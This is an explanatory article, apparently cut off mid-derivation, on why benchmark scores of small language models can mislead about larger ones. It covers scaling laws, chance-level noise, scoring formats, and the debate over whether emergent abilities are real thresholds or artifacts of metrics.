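# Why testing small models can mislead about larger ones: threshold effects and the limits of extrapolating benchmark scores

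## Model families, benchmark scores and scores at chance

Companies and research groups that build large language models usually train a series of models of different sizes in much the same way. They test the small ones on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and use the results to predict how a large one will perform before they pay to train it. These predictions are reliable for some measurements but not others, and they are least reliable when the small models score no better than guessing.

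Suppose a developer has three small models, with 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training). Each takes a test of 200 four-option questions and gets about 25% right, the score expected from random guessing. The developer is considering a model with 100 billion parameters, 100 times as many as the largest of the three. It might also score 25%, or it might score 60%, and the developer has to decide whether the small models' results favour either outcome.

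*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on MMLU, a four-option benchmark where guessing scores 25% on average. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the model with 175 billion scored 43.9%. A line through the first three scores would have been nearly flat and would not have predicted the fourth. On HellaSwag, an easier test of common sense, the small GPT-3 models started well above chance and scores rose more steadily with size, so the flat line was specific to these models on MMLU.

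### Scale, loss and scaling laws

Inferences from small models to larger ones are clearest within a model family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives the usual requirement that the models share an architecture and a training distribution (the mix of text they train on) and differ only in parameter count and amount of training. Comparisons across families mix the effect of size with the effects of architecture and training. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question sets, and it scored 48.9%, ahead of a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size.

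Scale means the size of a training run. Researchers measure it in parameters (N), training tokens (D, the word fragments a model processes during training), or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP). For standard language models, compute is roughly 6 × N × D. "A hundred times larger" is therefore ambiguous. Training a model with 100 times the parameters takes 100 times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, but 10,000 times if the text grows in proportion. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) caution that none of these numbers captures scale on its own. Their example is Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier model Gopher but used a similar amount of training compute.

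Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting each next token of text outside its training data, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the error is 0, and if it gave a probability of one in ten, the error is about 2.3.

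A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a score, to scale. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would still have, because text isn't perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having finitely many parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on finitely many tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

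The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published plot and traced the error to a fitting routine that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed values. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. If the developer in the example trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that this fit recommends, the formula gives:

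| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.44 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 | 2.91 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 |

The last row extrapolates the formula well beyond the runs used to fit it, the largest of which had a little over 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that on its own grid of 134 runs, the additive formula's error was 0.8% inside the fitted range and 5.2% on the few largest runs outside it. At a loss near 2, a 5% error is more than half the improvement the formula predicts from going from 10 to 100 billion parameters. A version of the formula in which model size and data interact cut the error on those largest runs to 0.7%. The additive form also lacks theoretical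 support and often fits worse than the alternatives, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

With a careful recipe, forecasts can be very accurate. The open-development project Marin trained a family of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the final loss before its largest run, which used 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one member of the family, the forecast was within 0.2%, based on models trained with 300 times less compute.

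Loss scales predictably partly because it averages a huge number of predictions on every kind of text. Each prediction can improve by any amount, so even small improvements lower the loss. A benchmark has only a few hundred or a few thousand questions on a narrow subject, and most benchmarks score each answer as either right or wrong. In the Delphi family, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, even while the probabilities the models assign to the correct answers improve smoothly. All three of the developer's small models used less compute than that.

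Some scores do not follow a smooth curve even after they move away from chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Performance on the others jumped late, fluctuated, got worse, or showed no trend that could be extrapolated.

### How answers become scores

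A metric is a rule that turns a model's output into a number. Exact match, common for arithmetic and short open answers, gives credit only when the output equals the reference answer. Partial-credit metrics give a fractional score, such as the share of digits or intermediate steps that are right.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score multiple-choice questions. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. In cloze scoring, the evaluator appends each option to the question without showing the others, and the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability.

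The choice between lettered and cloze formats can decide whether a small model scores at chance. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, ran 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in both formats. The eight weakest were near chance with letters and above chance with cloze. Among the strongest models the order reversed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores during training. Its lettered score stayed at chance until around 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was informative well before that. The early chance scores were therefore due at least partly to the model's difficulty with answering by letter.

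Cloze scoring favors short options, because long ones contain more tokens and are therefore less probable. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing the option's probability with and without the question. These corrections can lead to different choices. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only about 58% to 63% of the time.

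Multiple-choice questions are also an imprecise test of how well a model answers open questions, since recognising a right answer may be easier than producing one. When *Chronologic* (2026) offered models their own earlier wrong answers as options, all the reasoning models rejected them.

Under any of these procedures an evaluator can keep the probabilities themselves instead of reducing them to right or wrong. The log-likelihood of the right answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it; with the sign reversed, it is a loss on that one answer. The Brier score takes, for each option, the gap between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and adds up the squares. Lower is better. Both are continuous metrics, meaning that they register small improvements. Take one four-option question and three models of increasing size,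 with invented probabilities:

| Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Counted as | Loss on right answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | wrong | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | wrong | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | right | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Accuracy treats the first two models as identical, though the second is plainly closer to the right answer.

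### Chance and the noise around it

The chance level is the score that guessing would earn. It is 25% when every question has four options and practically zero under exact-match scoring. When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average chance of guessing each question correctly. This average is 28% for the exam questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026). A LLaMA model scored 31.0% on those questions, which was not a statistically significant difference from guessing.

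A model can score near chance without guessing. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 22.97% on MMLU and answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. The score of such a model is roughly the share of questions whose correct answer is "A", so it carries almost no information about the model's knowledge.

Even with a sound format, a score is only an estimate of a model's true success rate. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score over n questions varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the developer's test that is √(0.25 × 0.75/200) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points, so about 95% of models that guess at random would score between 19% and 31%. Suppose one of the small models has a true success rate of 28%, one standard error above chance. To rule out guessing at the customary 5% level,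 it would need 61 right answers out of 200, which it would reach only about one time in four. The developer would usually conclude that the model was at chance when it was already above it. Detecting such a model four times in five would take about 1,300 questions.

The floor is the range of scores indistinguishable from chance. It reaches about 30% on a test with 200 questions and about 27% on one with 1,000, so its height depends on the test as much as on the model. Open-ended tasks also have a floor, at zero, because a model that fails all 200 attempts may still have a true success rate as high as 1.5%. A test's resolution is the smallest difference it can detect, and more questions or attempts improve it.

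More questions reduce sampling error but not other kinds of error. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so the standard error at chance is only 0.36 points. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0%, nearly three standard errors above chance, but a model could also reach that score by slightly more often choosing the answer letters that are correct a little more often. Gu and colleagues cut five of their ten tests to a sample of 1,000 questions because they judged that variation from things like prompt wording outweighs the precision that more questions would add. Scores for single MMLU subjects are much noisier, since some subjects have only 100 questions, which makes the standard error at chance over 4 points.

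### Three inferences and three explanations

The developer might want to draw three kinds of conclusion from three scores of 25%, and each needs different evidence. The first is a forecast of the 100-billion-parameter model's score on this test. That requires a trend to extend, and three scores at chance don't provide one. The second is that models of this kind cannot do the task, or cannot do it without some change of method. This claim is weaker than a forecast because it gives no number, but stronger because it is meant to hold at scales nobody has tried. The third is a ranking. A developer who trains small models on two different mixtures of text to learn which will serve the large model better needs only the order to carry over. Scores of 24% and 27% on the 200-question test would not establish the order even at small scale, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points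 if the two models err independently.

All three inferences become unreliable when there is a threshold effect, meaning that a score stays at the floor over a range of scales and then rises clearly above it. Researchers explain such thresholds in three ways. Wei and colleagues describe emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so a jump in the score reflects a change in what the model can do. A rival explanation is that models improve gradually with scale, but an all-or-nothing metric hides the gains until they are large. The third explanation is luck and tuning. Whether a small model shows an ability may depend on its seed (the random number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its data) and on settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that small models are especially sensitive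 to these settings.

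## The view that some abilities appear only above a certain scale

On the first explanation, small models score at chance because they can't do the task, while a larger model of the same family can. Wei and colleagues gave this view its usual form in 2022. Their definition of emergent abilities adapts an idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that large systems have properties nobody could find by extrapolating from a few of their particles. If the definition applies, extrapolation fails because the small models' scores contain no trend that leads to the ability. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists this failure of extrapolation first among the reasons emergence is notable.

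### The cases from 2022

The evidence was a survey of results from several model families, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Most of the cases used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no further training. The table lists some of these cases and the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above chance. The last column gives the ratio of that model's training compute to that of the next smaller model in the family.

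| Task | Family | First size above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 |
| Four- and five-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
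| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |

GPT-3's arithmetic results are the clearest example of a sudden rise. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The MMLU results are weaker evidence of a sudden rise. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but the Gopher and Chinchilla families had no model between 7 billion parameters and their largest, so their scores could have climbed steadily across that gap.

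Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped models trained with about 10^23 FLOP. A developer who tested either technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

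The broadest evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of them by hand. They listed 58 tasks that improved smoothly with scale, 67 that stayed near chance and then rose, and 45 that stayed at chance for every model. The other 40 fit none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. Of the 67 that rose late, 42 did so only with PaLM, whose largest model had 540 billion parameters. Thresholds were therefore common in 2022, but smooth improvement was nearly as common, and the counts depended on what the two people considered "near chance".

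One objection to this view is that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress (see the next section). Wei and colleagues tested this on six BIG-Bench tasks and found it partly right. The smaller LaMDA models scored at chance, but their loss on the correct answers was already falling with scale. On three tasks with written answers, though, scores jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. These results fit a weaker version of the view, in which small models have some of what a task requires but too little to do it.

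Performance on one task can jump with scale even when loss follows a smooth scaling law. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to a seasonal average, which is predictable even when the weather on a single day, like a single ability, isn't. Suppose a task depends on one token in 100,000, and a larger model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from one in ten to nine in ten. The loss on them falls by about 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only about 0.00002, too little to notice. Because single abilities can jump this way, Ganguli and colleagues concluded that harmful ones may also appear only in large models, so studies of harm in small models may miss them.

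### Loss thresholds in place of size thresholds

Parameters and compute are indirect measures of how much a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss instead. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch, using models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens.

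On each benchmark, scores from models of all sizes fell on one curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same if their losses were equal. On most benchmarks, the scores formed a separate curve for each model size when plotted against compute.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school-maths benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues suggest that the threshold appears because these tasks are harder. They point out that RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, showed no threshold.

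They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option began to rise only near the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its probability on "A" averages a Brier score of 1.5 when the four letters are equally often correct, and a model that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the answers, and the models reached that only after the loss threshold.

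This is the best evidence that thresholds can remain after a change of metric, but part of the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval could be a threshold for answering by letter. Du and colleagues' worked example suggests that the probabilities were for the letters A to D. In the OLMES tests described earlier, one model's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance long after its cloze score had become informative. Answering by letter can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer. However, GSM8K gives credit only for an exact final answer, and Du and colleagues did not rescore it with a continuous metric.

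A loss threshold implies a size threshold. With the number of training tokens fixed, loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N0 and α are fitted constants. If the ability appears at loss η, setting L(N) = η and solving for N gives the smallest model that has it:

N = N0 / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

The required size grows quickly as the threshold η approaches L∞, so a small error in the threshold can greatly change the estimated size. We can illustrate this with the loss formula and constants from the previous section if we pretend that they apply to these models. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 6 billion parameters and 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A threshold of 2.3 would take only 1 × 10^21 FLOP and a threshold of 2.1 would take 2 × 10^22, so an uncertainty of 0.1 in either direction produces a twentyfold range of compute.

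More training text can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. By the same formula, a model with 300 million parameters can't get below a loss of 2.36, even with unlimited text. A model with 1 billion parameters could reach a loss of 2.2, but only after training on more than 20 trillion tokens.

Du and colleagues found that equal loss gives equal scores among models with the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. Losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable, so a developer can't apply the threshold of 2.2 to another model family. The researchers checked the finding on two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, and most points fell on common curves. But they couldn't test the thresholds on either family, because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers hadn't released checkpoints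 saved during training.

A later experiment shows what happens when the training text differs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a study in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, in one run on Basque alone and in another with 20% English mixed in. The two models predicted Basque text almost equally well. The model trained with English jumped eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only model never improved, because it had lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues treat this as a direct contradiction of Du's result. It is better evidence that Du's result depends on keeping the training text fixed, since the two runs used different mixtures and the comparison covered Basque text only.

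### What might cause a threshold

Wei and colleagues offered two possible causes but said neither was established. The first is depth. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a problem that takes a long chain of steps may need at least a proportional number of layers, and larger models usually have more.

The evidence for this is indirect. For eight-digit addition, fine-tuning models to write out their intermediate results began to help at only 40 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed 175 billion to add four- and five-digit numbers without writing anything out. This fits the idea that the number of steps is the obstacle, but the comparison is loose because GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on addition. The BIG-Bench lists are evidence against it, since tasks labelled as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to have thresholds, and arithmetic and mathematics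 had a fairly low share of them.

The second proposed cause is capacity, because a model that answers questions from memory needs enough parameters to store the facts. In a controlled experiment reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 320,000 biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. With the share of biographies fixed, small models could complete almost none of the facts, but above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when they made up a larger share of the training data.

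Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, even though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

These small models had room for some of the facts. Earlier work had found that models trained on biographies alone store a number of facts proportional to their size. The threshold comes from competition between the biographies and the web text. Let M be a model's capacity, and suppose its loss on web text is A/M^α + C. One more unit of capacity used for web text lowers that loss by about αA/M^(α+1), a gain that shrinks as the model grows. A unit used for biographies lowers the total loss by an amount that depends on how often each fact appears in the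 training text, and this gain stays constant until the model has stored all the facts. Training that minimises total loss therefore allocates capacity to web text until the first gain falls below the second. The minimum frequency at which the model learns a fact is thus proportional to 1/M^(α+1). If α is 0.35, ten times the capacity lowers this frequency about 22-fold.

Gu and colleagues confirmed this power law on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. They also found similar thresholds when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts. They warn developers that small models tested on a narrow subject may give "little to no predictive signal" about larger ones.

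The result is better evidence for a threshold for a single fact than for one on MMLU. Every biography appeared equally often, so all of them became worth learning at about the same model size. Facts in real text vary enormously in frequency, and by the same theory each has its own threshold. Scores on a test that covers many subjects would then rise gradually with model size, because models would learn common facts first and rare ones later. The theory alone doesn't explain why scores on a whole benchmark would stay at chance and then rise.

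A third possible cause is that a task needs several sub-skills at once. Suppose it needs five, and the model fails if any one of them fails. If each works half the time, independently of the others, the model succeeds 3% of the time, and if each works 90% of the time, that rises to 59%. Steady improvement in the sub-skills can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. Wei and colleagues proposed testing this in future work with a synthetic task built from sub-tasks. Of the possible causes, this cause is the closest to the rival explanation, because measuring the sub-skills separately would show smooth progress.

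Research on the internal workings of models offers some evidence about sub-skills. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues of how models continue an abstract pattern such as ABA. Yang's team found that early layers turn words into abstract symbols, middle layers predict the next symbol, and late layers turn it back into a word. This sequence appeared in three modern model families, at sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-2 models, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, lacked a robust version of the first step and did poorly on the task. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because GPT-2 is also older and its developers trained it on different text.

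Of the three causes, capacity has the strongest experimental support, and it has that support mainly for small models and artificial data.

### Where the threshold lies

People who hold this view accept that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. Wei and colleagues say that better data, architectures or training procedures may produce an ability at a smaller size, and their own examples show this. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic, and a smaller PaLM model solved some tasks that larger models from other families could not. Instruction tuning first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Du and colleagues add that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

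This concession makes the view more plausible but less useful for forecasting. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed can still expect thresholds, but can't use results from other model families to locate them. Nor can anyone apply the definition in advance, because an ability counts as emergent only after someone has tested a model that has it. Under this view, a larger model might succeed on any of the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which every model was at chance in 2022, but there was no way to tell which. Wei and colleagues themselves say that some abilities may never appear.

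Loss thresholds have the same weakness. The 28 smaller runs in Du's study all stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. If the team had trained only those models, it would have known that their losses were too high, but not how far below them the threshold lay. It found the figure of 2.2 because it also trained models that crossed it. The developer in the running example has only small models, all with predicted losses above 2.5, against 1.96 for the large one. If the threshold for this test were 2.2 on the developer's own text, the large model should score above chance, but the developer can't establish that threshold from three scores of 25%.

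The biographies are a partial exception. Because Gu and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could fit the required frequency at several model sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. This requires a task simple enough for small models to pass the threshold with favourable data, and most benchmarks are not that simple.

Berti and colleagues conclude that the debate is still open. They judge that changing the metric removes some of the jumps but not all, and that loss and ability are correlated, probably because they share a common cause. They would count an ability as convincingly emergent only if researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that produces it. They report that researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but that most of the 137 in Wei's catalogue remain untested.

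The survey also reports the largest statistical challenge to the view. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. On all twelve, scores changed continuously with size, with no sharp transition, though they sometimes fell before they rose. This is good evidence against a universal size at which models acquire an ability, but weaker evidence about any one family, because the analysis pooled models with many different recipes. If each recipe has its own threshold, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually even when each family's curve is steep.

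## The view that the threshold comes from how answers are scored

The second explanation is that the scoring rule creates the threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported thresholds appear because researchers chose metrics that turn a steady fall in errors into a sudden rise in the score. Another cause, they argue, is that tests often have too few questions to detect small models' rare successes. If they are right, small models' outputs can contain a trend that the scores do not show, and a different metric or a longer test may reveal it.

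### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from a model family whose loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^(−α)

Here c and α are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration, since any smooth decline would do. Unlike the scaling law for pretraining loss, it has no term for unavoidable error. That suits arithmetic, because the question completely determines the answer.

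Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of the right token is

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the evaluator scores it by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

Token edit distance is a more lenient metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to substitute, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving additions and deletions aside, its average is L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For answers of five tokens, the two metrics give:

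| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Exact match | Average token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token on average and adds 3 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong token on average, but adds 42 points.

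Putting the power law into p^L gives the exact-match score as a function of size:

score(N) = e^(−L(N/c)^(−α))

In this formula, multiplying L by five has the same effect as dividing N by 5^(1/α), so a longer answer has the same curve, shifted towards larger models. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which the scale needed to reach a given exact-match score on an answer with k parts grows by a factor of k^(1/α). If α is 0.35, about the exponent for parameters in the loss formula used earlier, the factor for five tokens is about 100. A family that handles one-token answers at 1 billion parameters would then need about 100 billion to do equally well on five-token answers.

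By the same algebra, longer answers shift the curve but don't make it steeper when model size is on a logarithmic scale. With α at 0.35, a rise from 8% to 80% takes a 1,000-fold increase in parameters, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose that much between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold increase. To produce that rise, the loss on the answer tokens would have to fall with an exponent of about 0.93. A smooth power law with that exponent also gives scores below 1% for models under 6 billion parameters, which is what Ganguli and colleagues reported, so the data are compatible with smooth improvement. But exact match is then only part of the reason for the jump, because it doesn't explain why the loss on addition fell much faster than pretraining loss usually does.

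### How many questions it takes to see a rare success

The first model in the table gets 0.243% of its answers exactly right. On a test of 100 questions, it scores zero with probability (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 78%. The evaluator needs about 1,230 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, and define a test's resolution as one divided by its number of questions.

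A score of zero still puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails all n questions, the 95% upper limit q satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q is close to 3/n. After 100 failures the true rate could be as high as 3%, which on five-token answers corresponds to a token probability of about 0.5. An evaluator who sees zero out of 100 therefore can't tell whether the model gets 30% of tokens right or nearly 50%.

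The number of questions needed to see a model succeed at least once grows very quickly with the length of the answer. If an answer has ten tokens and the model has a 0.3 probability of getting each one right, it succeeds about 6 times in a million. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success then requires about 500,000 questions, and few benchmarks have more than a few thousand.

### Tests on language models and vision models

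Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

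They then kept exact match as the metric and generated more questions. On this larger test, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

The longer test is stronger evidence than edit distance. Edit distance can improve for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic, such as a model learning to write a number of the right length or guess its first digit. A lucky guess gets a whole four-digit answer right only about once in 10,000 tries, so even a low exact-match rate is a sign of some ability to add or multiply. Neither test provides much information about the shape of the curve between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap in which most of the jump took place. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a third reason curves look sharp.

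They had only published results for other model families, so they checked which BIG-Bench metrics showed thresholds. They began with an existing "emergence score", which divides the range of a family's scores by the typical step from one size to the next. A family that scores 1, 2, 1, 2 and 42% gets an emergence score of 41, while one that scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% gets 4. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics had tasks with high emergence scores. Because a high score only suggests a threshold, they also used Wei's hand-annotated list of cases. Those cases fell under four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of them.

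The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most thresholds would appear under them whatever their cause. Several of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as scores for gender bias, and a metric used for few tasks has few chances to produce a threshold. The count does show that reported thresholds seldom come from metrics that register small improvements.

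Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some thresholds may result from searching many combinations of task, metric and model family. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they count about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the product is nearer 90,000. Even 90,000 combinations would produce a few apparent jumps by chance.

The LaMDA models' outputs on BIG-Bench were public, so the researchers could run a more direct test. They used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had a threshold under multiple-choice accuracy, and the thresholds disappeared. Du and colleagues' objection applies to this test, since the Brier score also improves when a model merely becomes less overconfident.

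Finally, they produced thresholds on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of abilities appearing suddenly. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters or digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric alone can create a threshold, but not that metrics created the thresholds seen in language models.

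Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The paper's experiments don't support either statement in that general form.

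### Sampling until a model succeeds

A longer test can detect rare successes, and so can more attempts at each question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The evaluator samples answers to a question until r of them pass, records the number of samples K, and estimates the success rate as r/K. In practice r is 1 or 2, and the evaluator stops after a large number of samples, such as 100,000. In small models they measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

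The PassUntil paper accepts the argument about resolution but rejects replacing the metric, because a smoother one doesn't tell an evaluator how often the model will succeed. PassUntil therefore keeps strict pass-or-fail scoring.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, r/K, is too high on average when successes are rare, because lucky early passes pull the average up. With r at 2, the average is about twice the true rate. With r at 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about nine times the true rate. When r is 2, the bias is similar for small and large models, so it distorts the trend across model sizes much less than it distorts the individual estimates.

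Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text, with up to 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula from the derivation above, which they write as

success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

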